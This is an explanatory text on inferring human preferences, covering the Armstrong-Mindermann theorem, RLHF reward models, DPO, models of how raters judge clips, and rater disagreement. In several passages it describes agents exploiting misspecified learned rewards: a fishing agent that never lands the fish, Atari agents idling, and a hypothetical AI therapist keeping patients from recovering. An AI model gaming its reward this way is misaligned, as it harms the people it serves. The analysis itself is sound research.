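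The proof assumes the person is noisily rational. Without such an assumption, the observer has to infer both what the person wants and how well the person pursues it from the same behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that no amount of observation can separate the two.

### Planners and the cigarette

Armstrong and Mindermann represent a person as a reward function R and a planner p, which maps any reward function to a policy. The planner therefore contains all the person's skill, bias and confusion. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π. Armstrong and Mindermann also assume that the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so watching the person further would add no information.

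Their first theorem is that for every policy π and every reward, some planner maps that reward to π. To prove this, let p be the planner that returns π for every reward. Behaviour alone therefore cannot rule out any reward.

Take a person with one choice, who lights a cigarette. Three very simple pairs fit:

| Reading | Reward for lighting | Reward for not lighting | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the higher reward |
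| Anti-rational | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lower reward |
| Indifferent | 0 | 0 | Lights the cigarette whatever the rewards are |

A helpful machine built on the rational reading would offer the smoker a light. Under the anti-rational reading it would take the cigarettes away, and under the indifferent reading nothing it did would matter. Most people would prefer a messier account, in which the smoker enjoys the cigarette, would like to live longer, and gives too much weight to the next five minutes, but that account fits the behavior no better than the others.

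Observing more of a person's behaviour doesn't rule out the implausible readings of what they want. Suppose the price of cigarettes goes up and the person smokes less. On the rational reading, the person likes smoking and also likes keeping money. On the anti-rational reading, the person hates smoking, wants to get rid of money, and keeps failing at both. Both readings predict the same behaviour at every price. Asking the person doesn't help either, because speaking is also behaviour, and an anti-rational person who wanted to be understood would say the opposite of what was true.

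What this ignorance could cost is a separate matter. The regret of a policy is the value it loses compared with the best policy for the true reward, Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R. Building on an earlier result about corrupted reward signals, Armstrong and Mindermann note that for any policy π the machine might follow,

$$\max_{R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi, R) \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{2} \max_{\pi', R} \mathrm{Reg}(\pi', R)$$

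The cigarette example shows why the bound is half the largest possible loss. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, so that the largest possible loss is 2, and the machine hands over a lighter with probability q. If smoking is worth 1 and abstaining −1, the expected loss is 2(1 − q). If the values are reversed, it is 2q. For any q, at least one of these is 1 or more, so no strategy has a smaller worst-case loss than tossing a coin. This bound applies only to the worst case. A machine with some reason to think anti-rational smokers are rare could expect to do much better, but that reason would have to come from something other than the smoker's behaviour.

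### Why the simplest explanation does not help

Scientists constantly face this sort of problem, since infinitely many theories fit any set of observations, and they usually prefer the simpler ones. The main result of the 2017 paper is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, doesn't rule out the anti-rational smoker, even though that explanation looks contrived.

The paper measures the complexity K of an object by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the person's behaviour can be run to reproduce the policy, so it must contain about as much information as the policy does. The degenerate pairs contain hardly anything else. To build the indifferent one, a programmer takes the policy, wraps it in a planner that ignores its input, and attaches a reward of zero. The rational one needs a reward of 1 for whatever the policy does and an instruction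 to pick the largest. So for every compatible pair (p, R),

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(p, R) + c$$

where p_π is the indifferent planner and c is the length of a few short instructions. No account of the smoker, however sensible, can be simpler than the indifferent reading by more than c.

The same reasoning applies if we take an account that people would accept, reverse the sign of its reward, and have the planner reverse it back before using it. The behaviour is unchanged and the program is only slightly longer, so a preference for simplicity barely helps us distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

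Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the sensible account is more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to specify every bias and its size. In one experiment on anchoring, for example, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to include why the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann present the claim about complexity as a conjecture with qualitative support. Even if it is false and the sensible account is only as complex as the degenerate ones, the observer still cannot pick it out.

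A better objection is that the length of a program depends on the programming language. One could design a language in which the true account of what people want is written as the single character "0" and every rival takes thousands of pages, and Occam's razor would then select the true account. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and restrict their claim to "reasonable" languages, in which operations like taking a maximum or reversing a sign are short. They admit that "reasonable" has no settled definition, so the theorem is less absolute than it first appears. But to design a language that favors the true account, someone would already have to know what people want, so the objection hardly offers a way to find out. Counting running time as well as length does not help either, because the indifferent planner runs about as fast as the policy it contains.

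### Normative assumptions

People nevertheless make these judgements routinely, and they tend to agree with each other. If they see a friend smoking three weeks after quitting, they conclude that the friend has had a lapse. Since the theorem applies to human observers too, Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. These "normative assumptions" are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. One might be that what somebody says calmly about smoking is better evidence of what they want than what they do during a craving.

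They describe their result as an instance of Hume's argument that one cannot derive an "ought" from an "is" without a further premise. Behaviour is the "is", the reward function is the "ought", and the planner is the missing premise. The comparison works for the logic of the argument but is less convincing as a claim about what a preference is, because a person's wants may be facts about the person even if behaviour does not reveal them.

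An appendix to the paper uses a hand of poker to illustrate this difference. Alice has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and have worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to have the tens. But she may instead be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have judged from his manner that he does have them. Both explanations fit her call, even though they give her opposite rewards. If Alice were a computer program, one could read the code to see whether it estimated Bob's hand from the cards or from his behaviour. Yet this would work only if the variables meant what their names suggested, and a brain has no labelled variables. Evidence from inside the head would therefore need interpretation as well, though it could rule out some explanations that behaviour cannot.

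Inverse reinforcement learning spares people the work of writing a reward, but someone still has to make assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and those assumptions are open to dispute. The paper cites one study in which Americans and Indians gave systematically different explanations of the same behaviour, and another in which participants changed their minds about which choice was rational after hearing an argument. Asking people what they want does not avoid this problem, because the order of the questions can change their answers.

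### What modest assumptions recover

Assuming that people are better than chance at getting what they want would rule out the anti-rational reading as a general account of anyone's behavior. It would leave the rational reading, under which a person who smokes a cigarette, misses an appointment or forgets a password wanted to do so. To improve on that reading, the observer has to specify which actions are errors.

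If we assume that people are noisily rational, we can recover the reward from their behaviour in two environments. This assumption allows for occasional slips but not for habits. If someone lights up on 95 per cent of the occasions when a cigarette is available, the formula puts the value of smoking above that of abstaining by σ ln 19, or nearly three times the noise level. Years of failed attempts to stop would look like a strong and steady preference for smoking. Economists usually resolve ambiguity by fixing the reward of one action in each situation, for instance by setting the value of leaving a shop empty-handed at zero. Rawat and Rust warn that if the fixed value is wrong, the model can fit the behaviour perfectly and still give the wrong reward and wrong predictions for new circumstances.

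In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) assume that every model of human behaviour contains some error, and work out exactly which errors the standard models can tolerate. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) shows that certain small errors in the human model can produce enormous errors in the inferred reward. It also shows that, under a further condition on the shape of the model called log-concavity, the error in the reward grows at most in proportion to the error in the model. Useful inference is therefore possible despite the theorem about planners, provided that the observer starts with a model close enough to the truth.

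Simulations suggest that a more accurate model of the demonstrator helps in inferring the reward. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) used artificial demonstrators whose true reward was known, so the experimenters could measure how much of it each method obtained. Methods that learned how the demonstrator planned did better overall than methods that assumed it was optimal or noisily rational. Assuming noise worked badly when there was none, and even a little noise was enough to make the assumption of optimality work badly. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) cites earlier work in which an observer who knew the demonstrator's bias learned more than it would have from a perfectly rational demonstrator. For example, a driver who never errs shows only which route is best, but one who errs more often when the routes are close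 in quality also shows how much better the best route is.

A reward inferred from real people's behaviour is harder to check, because nobody has their true reward to compare it with. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, studied 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 driving on a simulated motorway. The standard method assumes that people plan over the whole task. The researchers instead let the depth of planning vary with the situation, while keeping the same reward throughout. On episodes the model had not seen, this raised the share of actions it predicted correctly from 54.9 to 64.7 per cent for the pedestrians and from 62.9 to 71.8 per cent for the drivers. The better predictions are weaker evidence about what people wanted, since a model could predict every action and still have the wrong reward.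 Inferred planning depth also correlated with participants' answers to questionnaires on anxiety and impulsiveness, which is more interesting here because it links the planning model to something outside the task.

Most methods treat a person's policy as fixed, but the person may still be learning. Someone new to a city, for example, takes bad routes because they do not yet know the good ones. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers rewards from a person who is still improving, and makes a weaker assumption than noisy rationality.

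Experiments on the person can also help, within limits. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) considers a user who repeatedly chooses among options and learns from the results, while an observer sees only the choices. Suppose a restaurant serves a good meal 80 per cent of the time, but the user registers only half of the good meals. The user will behave exactly like an unbiased person whose restaurant is good 40 per cent of the time, however long the observer watches. If the observer then arranges a run of bad meals, an unbiased user will give up on the restaurant, while one with a strong enough confirmation bias will explain away the failures and go back. The test reveals confirmation bias but not the habit of overlooking good meals, because users with that habit recognise bad meals just as unbiased users do.

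This is consistent with the 2017 result. Biechy and colleagues gave their observer two kinds of user to choose between, and the experiment shows which kind is present. In Armstrong and Mindermann's setting, the observer already knows how the person would respond to any series of bad meals but lacks a list of the planners worth considering.

### Language models as a source of assumptions

Language models are trained on a great deal of what people have written about each other's motives, so they are an obvious place to look for that list. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, tested models from 2024 on both halves of the problem. In one task, the models predicted which of two gambles people would choose, using a dataset of about 13,000 such choices. When GPT-4o reasoned step by step before answering, its predictions had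 a correlation of 0.94 with the choice that maximises expected winnings, compared with only 0.48 for people's actual choices. When the model was asked to predict monkeys' choices instead, its answers were closer to what people chose than its predictions for people had been.

In the other task, the models saw which set of objects a person had picked and inferred what the person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with those that human participants drew from the same 47 observations. The two findings are consistent because psychologists have found that people also interpret others as more rational than they are. The models had learned how people explain behaviour better than how people behave. Newer models may well predict gambles more accurately, but that would be an improvement in forecasting choices rather than in inferring preferences.

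A model trained on human writing learns how people explain behaviour, which is arguably the right source of normative assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann define a reasonable account of somebody's wants as one that agrees with human judgements about rationality, and a model that reproduces those judgements supplies a good part of what their theorem shows to be missing. It would be unlikely to treat the smoker as anti-rational, and it can draw on plenty of writing about addiction. The theorem still stands, because the text is itself human behaviour and somebody has to decide to take it at face value, but that assumption is much easier to implement than a complete catalogue of biases. This assumption is least reliable for biases that people have not noticed. Psychologists identified many of the known biases only recently, and a model trained on earlier writing would have learned to mistake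 their effects for preferences.

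## Learning a reward from human comparisons

Inferring a reward from behaviour requires someone who can do the task. Nobody can demonstrate a backflip in a one-legged robot's body, but almost anyone can watch two attempts and pick the better one. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated robot to do backflips from 900 such comparisons, which took less than an hour of human time.

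Comparisons are also useful when a task has no correct answer. In *The Nature of Preferences*, Lambert prints two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, each from a different chatbot, and asks which is better. No fact settles the question, yet most readers will prefer one, including readers who couldn't write either. But choosing a poem is still behaviour, so an engineer who wants to learn from the choice needs an assumption about how people choose, just as the navigation company did with its drivers.

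### From choices to scores

The usual method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The hospital would have its language model write two summaries of the same medical report, and a doctor would choose the better one. After collecting several thousand choices, engineers would train a reward model, a network that takes in a report and a summary and outputs a score, until the summaries doctors chose tended to score higher than the ones they rejected. They would then train the language model to write summaries that the reward model scores highly. Doctors don't need to read these new summaries, so a few thousand choices can supply rewards for millions of attempts.

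The link between choices and scores is a formula that the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For a report x and two summaries y₁ and y₂, it gives the probability that a rater picks the first:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here r is the reward model's score and σ is the logistic function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). This is the formula for a noisily rational driver, with two routes and the noise level set to 1. Chess ratings work in much the same way, since the gap between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

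Suppose summary A scores 2 and summary B scores 1. The difference is 1, so the model predicts that a doctor will choose A with probability e/(1 + e), or about 73 per cent. The probability would be about 88 per cent for a difference of 2 and 95 per cent for a difference of 3.

Engineers fit the scores by minimising a loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the choice the rater made:

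$$\text{loss} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)\big]$$

Here y_w is the summary the rater chose and y_l is the one they rejected. If summary A scores 1 point higher than summary B and a doctor picks A, the loss is 0.31 and training widens the gap slightly. If the doctor picks B, the loss is 1.31 and training narrows the gap, with a push almost three times as strong. When 73 doctors in 100 pick A, the pushes cancel and the gap stays at 1.

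The scores therefore predict which summary raters will choose. Their zero point is arbitrary, because adding 5 to every score changes none of the predictions. Raters only compare summaries of the same report, so engineers could add a different constant for each report without affecting the loss. A summary that scores 4 may be poor, and may be worse than a summary with a score of 1 for a different report. Within a single report, the added constant does no harm, since it does not change which summary scores highest.

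The size of a difference is also easy to misread, because it depends on how consistently people choose, not on how much the choice matters. Suppose 99 in 100 doctors prefer a summary without a spelling mistake to the same summary with one, but only 60 in 100 prefer a summary that mentions a spot on the lung to one that leaves it out. The formula gives a difference of 4.6 for the first pair and 0.4 for the second. Training a language model on these scores would reward fixing the spelling about eleven times as much as mentioning the spot.

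### Training on the scores, or without them

In the last step, engineers usually subtract a penalty from the score, so that the language model maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, r(x,y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} \,\Big]$$

where π is the policy in training, π₀ is the policy it started from and β sets the strength of the penalty. The average of the logarithm is the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's outputs have moved from those of the starting policy. The penalty guards against overoptimisation, in which the policy finds outputs that score well but that people would not like.

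This objective also makes it possible to do without a separate reward model. For any reward r, the policy that maximises the objective makes each response more or less likely than before in proportion to e^(r/β). Rearranged, this gives the reward in terms of the policy:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)} + c(x)$$

The term c(x) depends only on the prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one score from another. Engineers can therefore put the policy's own probabilities into the loss and fit the policy directly to the raters' choices. Rafailov and colleagues proposed this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), in 2023. *InstructionCP* (2024), a paper on adapting language models to new languages, lists two further methods of this type. Identity preference optimisation works on pairwise preferences without assuming a reward model, and Kahneman-Tversky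 optimisation needs only a label marking each output as desirable or undesirable. These methods remove an engineering step, but they learn from the same human judgements and inherit any flaws in those judgements.

### Early results

Before 2017, researchers had learned rewards from people's comparisons mainly in small problems. Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind scaled the method up to video games and simulated robots. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips lasting one or two seconds and chose the better one, taking three to five seconds per pair. They could also call the clips equal or decline to compare them.

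The experimenters hid each task's true score from the agent but used it to check the results. With 700 human comparisons per task, agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight robotics tasks. Results were mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 comparisons each. Some agents did as well as agents trained on the true score, but the Qbert agent never got past the first level. Five hours of labelling at the US minimum wage cost about $36, compared with $25 for computing.

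The researchers asked for comparisons instead of scores because people compared clips more consistently than they scored them. They still assumed that a rater answers at random 10 per cent of the time, since people sometimes make mistakes even when one clip is obviously better. They also found that raters had to keep judging new behaviour as the agent improved. When all the comparisons came from the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same rally indefinitely.

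Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, and called the result InstructGPT. They hired about 40 contractors, who first wrote examples of good responses for GPT-3 to imitate. The contractors then ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts, so each ranking yielded between six and 36 pairs.

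The contractors agreed with one another on 72.6 per cent of comparisons. A second group, whose choices were not used in training, agreed 77.3 per cent of the time. The reward models predicted the choices of the contractors they had learned from with 72.4 per cent accuracy, and those of other contractors with 69.6 per cent. Some of the error is unavoidable because raters disagree. If raters choose independently and agree 72.6 per cent of the time, a perfect predictor of the majority view would match an individual rater between 73 and 84 per cent of the time. The match would be 84 per cent if raters disagreed equally often on every pair, and 73 per cent if they were unanimous on some pairs and evenly split on the rest.

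The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model to plain GPT-3 in 85 per cent of comparisons. They even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to GPT-3 with 175 billion. These results show that training produced answers the contractors liked better. Most of the prompts came from other people, and the contractors had to guess their purpose. InstructGPT also improved on a measure that is easier to check. On tasks such as summarising a given text, it invented information in 21 per cent of cases, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues described the outcome as alignment to the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their contractors and researchers, rather than to human values in general.

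### Comparisons in current training

Developers no longer need comparisons for everything InstructGPT did with them. In *Lecture 8* of a course on training language models, Lambert presents preferences as what developers use when there is no right answer, alongside demonstrations and verifiable rewards for tasks that have one. When a task has some structure, a program can produce the preference pairs. It can pair a correct solution to a mathematics problem with a wrong one and label the correct one as preferred. It can also prompt a model to describe the ocean with and without an instruction to use only lower-case letters, then label the answer that follows the instruction as preferred.

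People still supply comparisons on a large scale. ChatGPT has shown users two answers side by side and asked which they prefer, and other products collect a thumbs up or down. Laboratories also buy data from specialist vendors. Lambert says a typical contract is worth about $500,000, and that much of the first batches is thrown away while the buyer and the vendor work out what to ask for. Arena, which grew out of a public website for comparing chatbots, sells such comparisons to businesses that use them to evaluate models. It reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within eight months of starting to sell them.

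It is hard to tell how much these choices contribute to any one commercial model. Lambert calls preference data collection the most opaque part of the process, and names NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets as the best of the few that developers have published along with their methods. Laboratories rarely release the instructions they give raters, so outsiders cannot check whether a finished model reflects them. AI judges have also replaced human raters in some comparisons. The experiment by Yin and colleagues suggests one reason learned preferences are still used, since their reward model improved open-ended conversation.

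### Means and ends

Suppose an AI assistant sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. If she likes them, the assistant should cook them more often, but if she eats them for her health, it should look for a healthier ice cream. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, use this example to introduce a general problem with learning from choices, which is that people often choose things for their expected consequences.

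The 2017 method ignores this and assumes that raters judge a clip by its partial return, the reward earned within it. *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) gives an example where this is implausible. A robot is looking for treasure and loses a little reward with each step. One clip shows it taking one step away from the treasure, and the other shows it taking two steps towards it. The first clip has the higher partial return because it is shorter, but most people would prefer the second because the robot ends up closer to the treasure.

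They propose that raters add an estimate of the future to what they see. In the version that Marklund and colleagues use, a rater prefers clip h to clip h′ with probability

$$P(h \succ h') = \sigma\big(G(h) - G(h')\big), \qquad G(h) = V_*(s_T) + \sum_{t<T} r(s_t)$$

G(h) is the clip's total, and its sum covers the rewards earned during the clip. V_*(s_T) is the value of the situation at the end of the clip, meaning the total reward, beyond the long-run average, that an agent behaving perfectly could expect from then on.

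Now suppose that raters choose in this way but the engineers fit a reward model that assumes partial return. Take two clips that begin in the same situation s₀ and last one step, one ending in s₁ and the other in s₁′. The reward for s₀ appears in both totals and cancels, so the raters' choices depend only on V_*(s₁) − V_*(s₁′). The reward model explains the same choices by r̂(s₁) − r̂(s₁′). To fit them, it has to make the two differences equal. Marklund and colleagues prove that if such comparisons link all the situations together, directly or through a chain, and there are unlimited data, then

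$$\hat r(s) = V_*(s) + \text{constant}$$

The engineers meant to learn the reward but learned the value instead, so a situation that is only a step towards something good now gets its own reward.

To show how much damage this can do, the paper uses an environment with three states, which can be pictured as fishing. In the common state, the angler waits for a bite and earns 0. At each step, a fish bites with probability ε. Having a fish on the line is hard work and earns −1. The angler can then land the fish, which earns M, and must then go back to waiting. Before landing the fish, the angler can also stay in the current state, either by not fishing or by keeping the fish on the line without reeling it in.

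Take the paper's values, M = 20 and ε = 1/15. An angler who always lands the fish spends on average 15 steps waiting, one with the fish on the line and one landing it. That earns 19 over 17 steps, or 1.12 a step, which is the best possible average. Setting the learned reward for waiting to 0, the theorem gives these rewards:

| | Waiting | Fish on the line | Fish landed |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 0 | −1 | 20 |
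| Learned reward | 0 | 16.76 | 18.88 |

Under the learned reward, a policy that lands every fish earns (16.76 + 18.88)/17, or 2.10 a step, while a policy that keeps one fish on the line forever earns 16.76 a step. An agent trained on the learned reward will therefore never reel in the fish, and its true reward will be −1 a step, the lowest any policy can get.

The result holds even when the fish is not very valuable. Fishing is worthwhile only if M is above 1, and with ε = 1/15 the agent goes wrong whenever M is above about 1.08. The result also holds if the learned reward is a weighted average of true reward and value. With these numbers, a weight of 13 per cent on value is enough. Marklund and colleagues prove that any fixed weight on value, however small, is enough if M is large enough and bites are rare enough.

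A potential-based bonus for progress would not cause this, because it rewards only changes in the situation, whereas the agent receives the learned reward for every moment the fish is on the line.

The error does so much harm in this environment because the agent cannot return often to the state with the high true reward, and can remain in a state that has low reward but high value. If either condition is missing, rewarding means rather than ends may do little harm and can even help. In the driving game Enduro, Christiano and colleagues found that raters tended to reward any progress towards overtaking another car. Their agent outperformed one trained by the same algorithm on the game's own score. The agent trained on the score rarely overtook another car by chance, so it had little to learn from.

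The theorems about severe failure cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues expect that real reward models will seldom be an exact mixture of reward and value. Their evidence from larger environments comes from Atari agents that other researchers trained on learned rewards in 2018. In Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder to reach a key, the agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, the agent paced left and right under a window where a suspect was hiding, but that reward model also seems to have rewarded jumps that narrowly missed the suspect, which is a different fault.

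### Judging by regret

Another theory holds that raters judge how good the decisions in a clip were. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, measure this by regret, which is how much a clip falls short of the best that was possible from its starting point. If chance plays no part, the regret of a clip σ is

$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V_*(s_0) - \Big(\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r_t + V_*(s_T)\Big)$$

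Suppose an agent gets a reward of −1 for each step. In one clip it takes two steps towards a goal, and in another it takes two steps directly away from it. Both clips have a partial return of −2, but the first has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because the agent has wasted two steps and needs two more to get back. For tasks that involve luck, the full version of the model removes the effects of luck, so buying a lottery ticket counts as a bad decision even when the ticket wins.

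Knox and colleagues tested the theory with people recruited online, who learned the rules of a delivery game, with rewards described as money, and then compared short clips of the van. Removing participants who had misunderstood the game left 1,812 preferences from 50 people. The regret model predicted these with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for the partial-return model and 0.69 for guessing. This means the regret model typically assigned a probability of about 57 per cent to the choice a person made, compared with 54 per cent for the partial-return model. That is a real improvement, but neither model predicts individual choices well. The regret model also needed fewer preferences to learn rewards that produced good driving, although both models did well with enough data.

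If two clips start in the same situation and luck plays no part, regret and reward-plus-value predict the same choices, because V_*(s₀) cancels. Their predictions can differ when the starting points differ. For example, one clip might show an angler idly holding a hooked fish, and another an angler waiting patiently for a bite. A rater who counts future value will prefer the first clip, while a rater who judges by regret will prefer the second, because the patient angler is making the right decision from a worse position.

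*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers what happens when raters judge by regret but engineers assume they judge by partial return. The engineers then learn the optimal advantage, which is regret with the sign reversed, and use it as a reward. In the fishing example, with rewards measured against the long-run average, keeping the fish on the line would earn −2.12 a step and landing it would earn 0, so the agent would land it. In general, the advantage is the true reward plus a potential-based bonus, which leaves the best policies unchanged. The paper offers this as a reason the partial-return assumption has worked so well in practice despite describing people poorly.

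The protection weakens when the learned advantage contains errors. The best action in every situation should earn exactly 0, but comparisons do not determine the zero point, and a small positive reward for going in a circle is enough to stop an agent from ever finishing its task. Knox and colleagues ran 1,080 trials in small grid worlds, comparing agents that used the learned advantage as a reward with agents that took the action with the highest advantage. Performance differed in 75 trials, and in 73 of those the total reward available from the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

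Regret also presumes that raters know the best course of action. Suppose a rater wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of a grid will reappear on the right, next to the treasure, and so prefers clips in which it goes left. An engineer who assumes that the rater understands the grid will conclude that the rater wants the robot on the left. Marklund and Van Roy therefore fit the reward and the rater's estimate of the future as two separate functions, and use only the reward to train the agent. They work out when each approach would recover the raters' goals from unlimited comparisons:

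| What raters judge by | Engineers assume partial return | Engineers assume regret | Engineers fit reward and value separately |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial return | Yes | No | Yes |
| Regret | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct | Only if raters' beliefs are correct |
| Reward plus expected future | No | No | Yes |

In a simulation, two raters wanted a robot to reach the same corner of a 25-square grid, but one believed the robot could pass through walls. The method recovered the same reward from both. It needed roughly 15,000 comparisons to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the reward's range, which is a large number for such a small grid. Learning was faster when both clips in a pair ended on the same square, because the raters' expectations about the future then cancelled out.

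### Means and ends in language models

InstructGPT's training scored each response once, as a complete episode, so the model could not return to a promising situation and collect the reward again. When raters judge a single response, their concern for the future may even be useful. If doctors prefer a summary because they expect it to bring the patient back for a second scan, the score reflects a benefit that lies outside the text.

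Knox and colleagues point out that developers of early chatbots trained each reply in a multi-turn conversation as though nothing followed it, which makes little sense if the score is a reward to be added up over the conversation. It does make sense if raters judge by regret, because the best reply is then the one with the highest advantage, and the advantage already accounts for the rest of the conversation.

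The problem described by Marklund and colleagues could recur if developers summed a learned reward over many turns. They imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Patients in treatment often practise resisting a compulsion, such as washing their hands, for a minute at first and then for longer. If professional raters prefer transcripts in which a patient manages the first minute, the reward model will score that minute highly. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI could collect more reward by having the patient repeat the first minute indefinitely. A developer who noticed this behaviour would correct it, but the example has both features that caused the failure in the three-state environment.

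Even with one response per episode, the score includes the raters' beliefs about what works. Suppose the doctors think that a calm patient is more likely to attend the second scan, and so prefer summaries that describe the spot on the lung as nothing to worry about. The reward model will learn to favour reassurance. If reassured patients are actually more likely to skip the scan, training the language model on this reward will lead it to write summaries that lower attendance.

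## Raters who disagree and raters who are mistaken

Other doctors would reject the reassuring summary. Suppose five doctors compare it with a version that gives the date of the second scan and the reason for it, and split three to two. Engineers usually record the majority's choice as the label for the pair and discard the split. The information lost depends on why the doctors disagreed.

### Carelessness, knowledge and values

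One doctor may have been tired and clicked on the wrong summary. Such mistakes can favour either summary, so they tend to cancel out as the panel grows. If each of five raters independently picks the better summary 70 per cent of the time, the majority picks it 84 per cent of the time.

Another doctor may know something the others don't, for example that reassured patients often skip the scan. Suppose 30 per cent of doctors know this and choose the better summary, while the rest choose the reassuring one. A majority of five doctors picked at random will then choose the better summary only 16 per cent of the time, and a majority of fifty almost never will. Engineers would do better to tell every rater this fact or give more weight to the raters who already know it.

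Or the doctors may agree about all the facts and disagree about how much a year of worry matters compared with a slightly better chance of attendance. Neither side has made an error, so averaging their ratings corrects nothing, and a bigger panel would only measure the split more precisely.

All this assumes that each rater has a view, but *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many do not. It starts from survey research of the 1960s, in which people asked the same political question months apart often answered almost at random. Other people form a preference only when asked, so it changes with the wording. For example, more people choose a treatment when told it has a 90 per cent survival rate than when told it has a 10 per cent death rate. Raters may also be judging different things. If one takes "helpful" to mean informative and another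 emotionally supportive, they need clearer instructions, and a compromise between their scores would measure neither quality.

Ghafouri and colleagues looked for raters who contradicted themselves in two existing datasets. Leaving out the most inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts and moved average ratings by about 13 points on a 100-point scale, so the inconsistent answers had not cancelled out. Consistency is an imperfect test, because a rater who always reads "helpful" as "informative" will pass it. A filter that changes so many verdicts also needs checking, since the raters it removes may hold different views from the rest as well as less stable ones.

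### How often raters disagree, and why

Most public preference datasets can't be used to study disagreement between raters. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) points out that the major ones either have a single rater for each item or publish only a consensus label. For *Diverging Preferences* (2024), Zhang, Wang and colleagues obtained the individual raters' verdicts for two of them, MultiPref and HelpSteer2. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs of responses, with four raters for each. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, with three to five raters for each, and its original release left out the samples with the most disagreement.

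The researchers counted a pair as divided if raters disagreed about which response was better, unless every preference was slight. By this measure, raters were divided on 39 per cent of pairs in MultiPref and 24 per cent in HelpSteer2. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.27 and 0.39. The researchers then read samples of the divided pairs and assigned causes to them. A pair could have several causes, so the columns add up to more than 100 per cent:

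| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length of the response | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preference rather than mistakes by raters. The table supports this, although the causes it lists are the researchers' own interpretations. Three of them classified the same 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed only moderately, with a kappa just under 0.6. Differences in knowledge would show up most clearly in the last row, because one rater may notice an invented fact that another misses. Disagreement over length can also involve knowledge, if the longer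 answer contains a warning that only some raters recognise as important.

Giving raters more information helps to separate mistakes from disagreement. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) found that human raters agreed more closely with a trusted set of labels when a language model helped them check facts, particularly on objective tasks. But trained raters still repeatedly came across pairs of responses that were too ambiguous or subjective to judge with any confidence.

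Professional training does not guarantee agreement either. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists independently rated 360 language model responses to invented messages about mental health, using the same instructions and scoring each response on eight factors. The intraclass correlation, which is near 1 when raters give the same scores to the same responses, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30, below the usual minimum of 0.40. The psychiatrists disagreed most about suicide and self-harm, and least about attention-deficit disorder. Some were consistently harsher than others, by as much as 1.69 points on a five-point scale.

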